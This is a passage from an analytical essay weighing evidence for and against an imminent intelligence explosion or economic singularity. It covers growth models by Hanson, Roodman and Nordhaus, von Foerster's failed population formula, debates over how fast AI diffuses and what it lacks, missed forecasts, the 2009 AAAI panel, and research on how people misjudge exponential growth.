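The transitions can happen without a sudden jump in output. In one version of Hanson's model, world output is a sum of exponentials, and the fastest-growing part is present from the beginning but at first too small to notice. Growth in total output speeds up gradually as that part becomes a larger share of the economy, as in the earlier table where AI output tripled every year.

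How abrupt a transition is also depends on how easily the new mode replaces the old one. Hanson found that the industrial revolution was smoother than the shift to farming because industry complemented farming, whereas farming substituted for hunting. An AI economy that still needed human workers, land and factories would presumably take over more gradually than one that could do without them.

### One accelerating curve

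David Roodman, an economist then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, replaced Hanson's separate modes with one accelerating curve. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, lets y stand for world output and assumes that

growth rate of y = s × yᴮ

Here s is a constant, and B describes how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy expands, and the formula gives infinite output at a finite date. The hyperbola 100/(100 − t) has a B of 1. Roodman uses estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE to put B at 0.55, which means each doubling of output makes the economy grow 46 percent faster.

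Growth can speed up because many people can use the same idea at once. In an example from Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles everything except technology, output doubles, as if there were a second copy of the economy. If technology doubles as well, each copy is twice as productive and output quadruples. The larger output allows four times as much investment, which adds four units of each input instead of one. Each input rises from two units to six, and output rises from 4 to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

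Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the economy becomes. Roodman therefore thinks that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than the steady growth that rich countries have had for two centuries.

Roodman also added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars, and ran 10,000 simulated histories. The real economy mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles. When he ran the model forward from 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. If the model is right, the chance that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

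There are good reasons to doubt that economic growth has been one continuous acceleration. Roodman repeatedly fitted a model of continuous acceleration to the data up to a given date and compared its forecast with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, so the industrial revolution looks like a break even under this model. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. The fitted curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037. Actual output was $73.6 trillion in 2019, so reaching that level would require average growth of 11 percent a year, about four times the present rate.

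Roodman does not expect infinite output. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest and could collapse as well as explode. When his model included natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated boom ended in a crash.

### How good are the early data?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, objects that nobody knows ancient growth rates well enough to fit such a curve. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he examined the evidence behind an influential 1993 paper in which the economist Michael Kremer claims that growth has risen in proportion to the size of the economy. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but he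 found almost nothing to show that this continued an older trend. A single transition would fit the evidence at least as well.

When growth is slow, small errors in population estimates can greatly change the calculated growth rate. Suppose historians believe that the population doubled between the years 1 and 1500, but the true figure for year 1 was one and a half times their estimate. In that case, the population rose by only a third, and the doubling time was about 3,600 years instead of 1,500. A commenter who defended continuous acceleration conceded that real errors could easily be larger than this.

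The same commenter argued that removing bad data does not make Hanson's series of modes more likely. Three exponentials have more parameters than one curve, so they ought to fit better, yet they are a poor fit to the relatively good data since 1500. The belief in separate revolutions also comes partly from the historical record that Garfinkel distrusts. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any value above zero leads to infinity.

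Roodman is right about the mathematics, but his estimate of B relies on many of the same uncertain figures. Without them, the evidence is mainly the acceleration of the last few centuries, which is compatible with either view. If growth has always accelerated with size, people should expect another acceleration by default. If the industrial revolution was a single event with its own causes, it shows that such breaks are possible but is little help in predicting when another will come.

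Philippon (2023) found in *Additive Growth* that total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. The yearly increase stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If he is right, history contains three breaks since the Middle Ages, and the percentage growth rate of productivity slowly falls between them.

### The population formula of 1960

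One hyperbola has already met its deadline. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years with the formula

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the date in years. The formula becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it is von Foerster's birthday and the fit had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The article claims that population would approach infinity only if it continued to grow as it had before, and Time reported that von Foerster did not believe it literally would.

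The next table compares the formula with rounded estimates of the actual population at the start of each year.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 7% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | over 10% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 3.4 times too high |

For 1 October 2026, the formula gives about 1.4 trillion people.

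The hyperbolic formula for world population did well for a surprisingly long time. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 update in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the population began to fall behind the formula only around 1993. The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and for about 25 years after that, the number of people alone still seemed to fit the formula. The growth rate has halved since its peak, whereas by the formula it should have reached 3.7 percent in 2000 and 14 percent in 2020.

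Von Foerster and colleagues attributed the acceleration to communication. Animals in a crowded environment compete for food, but people can share discoveries and work together, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. They calculated that, with the population data available in their own times, Charlemagne would have predicted the date when the population becomes infinite to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The trend broke within a decade of the article, even though the forecasts had seemed to be converging on the right answer.

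The population growth trend broke because of the demographic transition, the change from high birth and death rates to low ones. As Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains, medicine, hygiene and better food supplies had driven the growth by keeping more children alive, not by leading people to have more of them. Once most children survived, parents chose to have fewer, helped by contraception and the move to cities. Until then, more people had produced more ideas, which led to more food, which supported more people. After the transition, new ideas still made people richer, but richer people no longer had larger families.

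The article proposed halving the birth rate to stop population growth. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, but the population is still growing, partly because death rates have also fallen.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with data up to 2023. He found that growth was hyperbolic only from about 1700 to 2000, not for the two thousand years that von Foerster and colleagues had assumed. His curve for those three centuries reaches infinity in 2030. Because growth has slowed since 2000, he predicts that the population will peak in 2030, at about 8.2 billion. But his formula assumes that the peak falls on the date of the infinity, so he did not estimate the peak date separately from the data. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084.

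The failure of the population formula shows that a feedback loop can break even when people have the means to continue it. It is less clear that a loop driven by AI would break in the same way. Population growth depends on how many children people choose to have, whereas companies can buy more chips and run more copies of a program whenever that is profitable. If AI could replace human researchers, it would restore the link between output and the number of minds looking for ideas. The loop would then be more likely to fail for some other reason, such as a shortage of electricity or a lack of further discoveries.

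### Nordhaus's tests

If an economic singularity were approaching, some sign of it might already appear in national statistics. The economist William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate, looked for such signs in a working paper of 2015, which he later published as Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*

The answer depends mainly on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, including workers. Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25, high enough for machines to make up for a shortage of workers. Capital owners receive a growing share of income, and economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

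Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with the data. The forum summary *Are we approaching the singularity?* reviews the results.

| Indicator | Expected as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing down |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowing down |
| Price of capital goods | Falls ever faster | Falling slowly, except for computers |
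| Capital compared with output | Rises | Falling slightly |
| Capital's share of income | Approaches 100% | Rising slowly |
| Information technology's share of capital | Approaches 100% | Rising slowly |

Four of the six predictions failed. The indicators for the other two were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that they would need about a century or more to reach a singularity, so Nordhaus concluded that one was unlikely before 2100.

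He also considered whether consumers might cause one. According to Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, his test was whether products such as games, films and computers will eventually absorb most spending. Rapid progress in making them isn't enough. If the price of a product halves and people buy only 50 percent more of it, its share of spending falls by a quarter. Slowly improving parts of the economy, such as haircuts and nursing, then matter more to overall growth.

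Nordhaus's data are from before companies began buying AI chips on today's scale. Of his indicators, information technology's share of capital is the most likely to look different in figures for 2025 and 2026, because it responds as soon as the chips are installed. Productivity and wages would respond only when businesses used the chips to produce more.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested Philippon's idea across countries and periods and again found that productivity rises by constant amounts. They also found that professional forecasters expect this to continue. If productivity starts at 100 and gains two points a year, it grows by 2 percent at first but by only 1 percent once it reaches 200. This falling growth rate is the opposite of what Nordhaus's model predicts before a singularity.

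These results count against an acceleration that was already under way, but they are weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. In Nordhaus's model, growth speeds up because capital gradually replaces labour, and machines do no research. If AI began to improve itself, the rate of innovation would change first and the effects would appear in the national accounts later. In the earlier example, where AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles in a single year only four years after a year of 2 percent growth. All six of Nordhaus's indicators could look ordinary in that 2 percent year.

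## What is the case against expecting a discontinuity soon?

Ordinary economic figures are compatible with an explosion only a few years away, so people who doubt one need other reasons. Some argue that new technology spreads too slowly to transform an economy suddenly. Others think current AI lacks abilities it would need, or point out that people have repeatedly been wrong about when thinking machines would arrive since the 1960s. Critics often combine these objections, but each counts against a different claim.

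### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument that AI's diffusion will be slow. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use, as distinct from its invention. Although Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal," they compare it to electricity and expect it to matter as much as the industrial revolution, over a period of decades. In their account, a technology passes through four stages before it changes the economy, and something different limits the speed of each.

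| Stage | Example from programming | What limits its speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Better language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and some knowledge requires experiments on people |
| Products | Coding agents | Developers can't test freely where mistakes are costly |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to work with agents | People change their habits slowly |
| Adaptation | Companies write their own software instead of buying it | Organisations, laws and professions have to change |

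Adaptation is the slowest stage. Early factories ran all their machines from one large steam engine through belts and gears. Owners who replaced only the engine with an electric generator gained little. It took owners about forty years to work out that electricity could power each machine separately, which let them rearrange the factory around an assembly line. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July keynote at a machine learning conference, claimed that adaptation to AI has not really started even in programming.

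The essay's example of a slow product is the self-driving car. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because a car that learns from its mistakes on real roads can kill people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its reply to the essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, notes that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. On this view, the delay came from how much experience the software needed, and better AI might need much less.

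That reply is convincing for driving but less so for medicine. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. A more capable AI could waste fewer trials by choosing better drugs to test, but it could not speed up five years of follow-up.

### Adoption in 2026

Individuals have taken up AI quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached nearly 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Anthropic (2025) reports that 40 percent of US employees use AI at work, twice the share two years earlier. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80 percent of students at one elite college had adopted generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, probably because they already had the devices they needed and paid nothing.

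Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures count people who have tried AI, not what they do with it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) reports that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, less than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. Much of the dispute is about which uses of AI should count. AI Futures cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, one percentage point more than the year before.

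Firms are adopting AI more slowly than individuals. The share of firms using AI, measured by the same US Census Bureau question, rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve at that pace, half of firms would use AI by about the end of 2029 and nine in ten by about 2035. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found that large firms and knowledge industries were well ahead of small businesses, construction and wholesale trade in adopting AI.

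Effects on profit are harder to find. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies that report any effect on earnings has stayed at 37 percent, although the effect may have grown at companies that already had one.

Programming should be the easiest case for rapid diffusion, because programmers adopted AI early and their product is digital. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The study matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The next table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents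 that work alone.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each step because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which makes them strong complements. With that elasticity and equal starting shares, the production formula used earlier for researchers and compute implies that unlimited code would raise the output of one step by only 26 percent.

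Narayanan explains the pattern more simply. He divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code and delivering it, and estimates that writing the code was about a third of the work before AI. If that part took no time, a programmer could finish at most about 1.5 times as much.

The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not yet risen in any of them. The data don't show whether the additional apps are poor or users take time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where Narayanan expects the largest changes.

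These results fit slow diffusion, but the early years of a rapid transformation would produce similar ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that electricity also took decades to raise measured productivity, and that AI is spreading much faster.

### Inside the laboratories

An intelligence explosion could happen before industries such as construction adopt AI. AI Futures argues that the most important users are the AI laboratories, which face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can start using a new one immediately. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, described earlier, rose sharply within about six months, while the share of US firms using AI took eight months to rise by four percentage points.

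*Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement to where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that research advances through repeated use in the real world. If they are right, slow adoption would delay the intelligence explosion too. Their view seems more likely to hold in some fields than in others. A laboratory can generate and check millions of programming problems by itself, but it can't learn how a new treatment affects patients without treating any.

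Narayanan also denies that self-improvement in a laboratory would soon put everyone out of work. He treats recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as separate achievements, none of which guarantees another. Saying that an AI system "built its successor" could mean only that it tried thousands of small adjustments and kept the ones that worked, as automated tools have done for years, or it could mean that the system replaced the ideas of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. Even in the second case, hospitals, courts and regulators would have to change before most of the economy did. AI Futures replies that a superintelligence could help remove those obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut bureaucracy.

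Both sides reject the idea of a sudden jump in AI research itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. AI Futures agrees, and says its own model has very fast growth but no discontinuities.

Slow diffusion is a strong argument against a sudden economic effect, because it would delay one even if AI advanced abruptly. It is the main reason to doubt that world output will double within a year any time soon. But it isn't evidence against the abrupt advance itself. Narayanan says that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from self-improvement, and the 2025 guide says in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. *AI is not normal technology* similarly objects that a technology whose effects arrive gradually at first need not resemble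 earlier ones. Political or military effects might also come sooner than economic ones, because they would require far fewer people to adopt the technology.

### Abilities that AI may lack

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). His main reason is that text records little of what people and animals know about the physical world. He has calculated that in 16,000 waking hours, a four-year-old takes in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large model. He wants AI to learn from video and other sensory data, build a model of how the world works and use it to plan.

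Later results have contradicted some of LeCun's earlier arguments. In a January 2022 podcast interview, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly.

He also argued that errors must accumulate as a model writes, so long answers almost always go wrong. The earlier table of 20-step and 100-step tasks uses the same arithmetic, but models now make fewer errors and are better at noticing and correcting them. METR's time horizon could not have risen as it has if long tasks were bound to fail.

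The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks invent facts and fail unpredictably because they generalise poorly beyond the kinds of examples in their training data. He thinks they need help from symbolic reasoning, in which a program follows explicit rules. In March 2022 he published the article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 41 points since then. Progress continued past the point where he expected it to stall, but Marcus has not changed his view of what neural networks lack. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he disputes the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

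Marcus can reply that recent systems succeed partly because they write and run programs, which is a form of symbolic reasoning. But if so, developers have already begun to add what he says is missing, so its absence is no longer a reason to expect a long delay.

His complaint about reliability has better support. Narayanan's team tested models from three leading companies, released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points. An agent with 70 percent accuracy may always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, or it may fail at any task 30 percent of the time. A company can safely give the first agent the tasks it does well, but someone has to check everything the second one does. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, links this need for supervision to jobs. The journalist Derek Thompson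 quotes his claim that AI still cannot do any 2022 job from start to finish, "not even translator".

Narayanan thinks creativity is a larger gap. Models improve fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and nobody has a clear test for an original idea. He also suggests that people gradually improve their concepts as they think about a hard problem, so they can return to it better equipped the next day, and that current AI can't do this. He calls these ideas hypotheses and wants researchers to test them.

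The early evidence is mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. By contrast, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a forecast by AI Futures, mentions preliminary tests in which the newer Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas would work. Those tests used questions with checkable answers, so the result is compatible with Narayanan's view of creativity.

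AI systems may also soon gain abilities they lack today. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles described earlier, the best AI score rose from almost zero in March to well over half by September. These puzzles are much simpler than a research career, but the rise shows that the low March score was not proof of a deep limitation.

Someone who accepts LeCun's view that AI still needs a new idea should expect the change to come later, but not necessarily more gradually. Trends in chips and test scores can't show when somebody will have the idea, so there is less reason to be confident in a near date. But the need for a new idea is a much weaker argument against a discontinuity. Finding it is one of the few things that could cause a real jump, because developers would already have the chips, data and money to use it immediately.

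### Missed dates

The forecasts described at the start have a poor record so far.

| Forecast | Date | Position in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | By the end of the twentieth century | Missed |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | Within thirty years of 1993 | Missed, though his latest date, 2030, is still open |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
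| Kurzweil: the Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Good only thought his date more probable than not, so missing it does not show his estimate was unreasonable. But other forecasts were also too early. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Forecasts about particular jobs have failed too. About ten years ago, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, predicted that AI would make radiologists practically extinct within five years. Narayanan points out that their numbers have grown, partly because faster and cheaper scans increased demand.

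Missed dates should make people more doubtful that the event will ever happen, but they don't necessarily make it less likely to happen next year. Suppose someone in 1966 gave superintelligence a 50 percent chance of never arriving and spread the other 50 percent evenly over the next hundred years. By 2026, after sixty years without it, the chance that it will ever arrive should have fallen from 50 to 29 percent. But that 29 percent is spread over only the remaining forty years, so the chance for each coming year has risen from 0.5 to 0.7 percent.

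Forecasters have also been too cautious. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast of transformative AI assumed that better algorithms would raise efficiency by about 30 percent a year. In a retrospective quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander put the actual gain at 200 percent a year. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second. Cotra had relied on a study of an image-recognition task for which people had already found the easiest improvements.

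Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median short-term forecasts of 421 people with the results at the end of the year.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
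| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Although half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, the group underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure, but with the corrected figure they would still have forecast no more than about $19 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, likewise concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

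The same thing happened in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews the blog author's January predictions for the year. By early March, the forecast for the time horizon on software tasks already looked too low. In August, the author thought AI had also disproved a prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though this was less clear on closer inspection.

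Progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late, and AI had sped up AI research much less than the scenario supposed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. The group had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, so the rise does not prove that progress sped up.

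In the scenario, AI takes over programming around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75 percent of that pace, this would take 28 months and happen in mid-2027, and at 60 percent it would happen in early 2028. These dates assume that only technical difficulty slows development. The forecasters are also assessing their own predictions, and programming is only the first step towards the superintelligence in their scenario. Still, a delay of about a year is much smaller than Good's error, which is already more than 25 years.

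*Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) is similarly mixed in its assessment of an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the rest as open or too early to judge. The clearest mistake was expecting models that anyone can download to fall behind.

The record of missed dates is a good reason to distrust any precise date, including those in *AI 2027*, and to allow for a long delay. It doesn't justify ruling out the next few years, because recent forecasts of test scores and revenue have often been too low. We also can't tell from a wrong date how fast AI would improve once it could do its own research. To reject the discontinuity itself, a critic needs an argument like Thorstad's, that the feedback will be too weak or stop too soon.

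## Why do proponents say the possibility is under-considered?

More than half a century passed between Good's paper and Thorstad's objections, and few academics argued for or against the intelligence explosion in that time. Its proponents have complained about this silence as much as about bad counterarguments. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had not taken an interest in the subject, though one might expect them to. Good was an eminent academic, but few of his colleagues appreciated his article at the time. Most of the later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, an independent organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chalmers thought the idea's speculative flavour had perhaps put academics off.

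Chalmers acknowledged some exceptions, such as the symposia on superintelligent machines that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. Philosophers began to pay more attention soon after Chalmers complained. His article drew 26 commentaries within two years and now has 427 citations. Even Thorstad mentions two volumes of essays on the hypothesis and says it has found "no shortage of advocates".

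Whether a subject is under-considered depends on how much attention it deserves, and counting papers can't settle that. Chalmers thought the Singularity would be one of the most important events in the history of the planet. By that standard 427 citations are very few, but someone who is sure it won't happen would consider them too many.

### The AAAI panel

The best-documented case of experts dismissing the idea is a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz, convened it in 2008 and chaired it with the computer scientist Bart Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering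 in 1975.

In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that a group of leading AI researchers felt "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One subgroup that examined these fears concluded that the public, science fiction writers and futurists dwelt too much on radical outcomes. It suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning their attention to shorter-term problems. Chalmers made the opposite complaint a year later, that the singularity was neglected.

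The subgroup also wanted to share the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort", but Horvitz and Selman did not give those reasons or a probability. The closest they came to a reason was a comparison between their meeting and the biologists' meeting in 1975. The biologists had faced urgent, fast-moving developments, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", which many AI scientists found disappointingly slow. Slow progress is a reason to expect AGI to arrive late, but it does not imply that the takeoff would be gradual.

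Still, some panel members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish different kinds of it, which they expected would help people judge how likely each was. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to reassure the public, since it is difficult to know that something is unlikely before defining it. The 2009 report was still in its interim version when Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted it in a book on the Singularity as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*.

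In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency. The warnings came from outside AI, and the panel thought them alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. On this account, they changed their minds because of results rather than better arguments, which is a reasonable way to form a view about timing but leaves little time to prepare if the results come late.

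### Waiting for an alarm

Yudkowsky thinks people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. He cites a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 percent of the time. People don't want to be the only one in the room to panic, even though the smoke was equally good evidence of a fire in both cases.

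In a passage reprinted in the blog post *What's a fire alarm for?*, Yudkowsky observes that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. An alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody loses face by leaving. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argues that AGI will have no such alarm, and that people who are waiting for an event that makes it respectable to worry will still be waiting when AGI arrives.

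AGI also may not look close when it is close. Yudkowsky claims that important inventions often seem decades away five years before they appear, even to the people working on them. His examples include Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for another fifty years, though the two of them flew in 1903.

A reader on the forum MetaFilter replied that AI had the opposite problem, because people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than he had been alive. Both may be right. If AGI could seem much nearer or further away than it is, then how close it seems is weak evidence of when it will arrive. But Yudkowsky's examples are all inventions that did arrive. People have thought for decades that fusion power was decades away, and so far they have been right.

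The change that Selman described also counts against part of Yudkowsky's argument. A series of advances in machine perception, rather than any single event, made concern respectable among many researchers within about five years. The smoke experiment can't show whether there is a fire, because people who are hiding their alarm look just like people who have correctly decided that there is no danger. Anonymous surveys are a better way to tell the two apart, since nobody risks embarrassment by answering one.

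### Intuitions about growth

Another explanation, illustrated by Kurzweil's story of the lily pads, is that people underestimate exponential growth. In a classic experiment published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people a pollution index that rose from 3 in 1970 to 148 in 1974 and asked them to estimate its value in 1979. The index grew by a factor of about 2.7 every year, so the answer was about 22,000. Ninety percent of participants guessed less than half of that.

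*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* summarises the error in a simple model. People continue the series at a steady rate, but they typically use less than a fifth of the true exponent. For the pollution index, this means multiplying by at most 1.2 each year instead of 2.7. Over the five missing years, the true index grows 148-fold, while their estimate grows less than threefold.

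Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and criticises researchers for citing it for decades without checking it. But the bias also appears in experiments that don't depend on that study. In one from March 2020, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses lay almost on a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 46 percent. People whose mistake was corrected were more willing to support restrictions, so the bias can affect policy.

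How much people misjudge exponential growth depends heavily on how the question is phrased. *Intuition and exponential growth* tested people on epidemics growing at two speeds, giving some a daily percentage and others a doubling time. The correct answers correspond to thirty days of growth from 974 cases.

| Growth as described | Correct answer | Median answer | Share of biased answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
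| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubles every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

For the faster epidemic, the median answer was about 67 times too low when people saw a percentage but only about four times too low when they saw a doubling time. Other changes of format also help. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people who saw a curve on a logarithmic scale made predictions close to the true value. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that the bias was much smaller for falling quantities than for rising ones. A growing population, for example, can be shown as a shrinking amount of land per person. When the falling quantities were numbers, about a quarter of the participants got the answer right.

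These results are only indirect evidence about AI. People who study AI mostly use doubling times and logarithmic scales, and they know more mathematics than the average participant. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that mathematical knowledge reduced the bias. The bias may explain why voters or politicians overlook AI, but it poorly explains the AAAI panel's scepticism.

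The experiments also rely on the curve continuing, which is disputed in the case of AI. Anyone who trusted von Foerster's population formula would have been wrong even with perfect intuitions about growth. AI forecasts also do not always err in the direction this bias would cause. The forecasters Epoch AI surveyed about 2025 underestimated AI companies' revenue but overestimated progress in fixing software.

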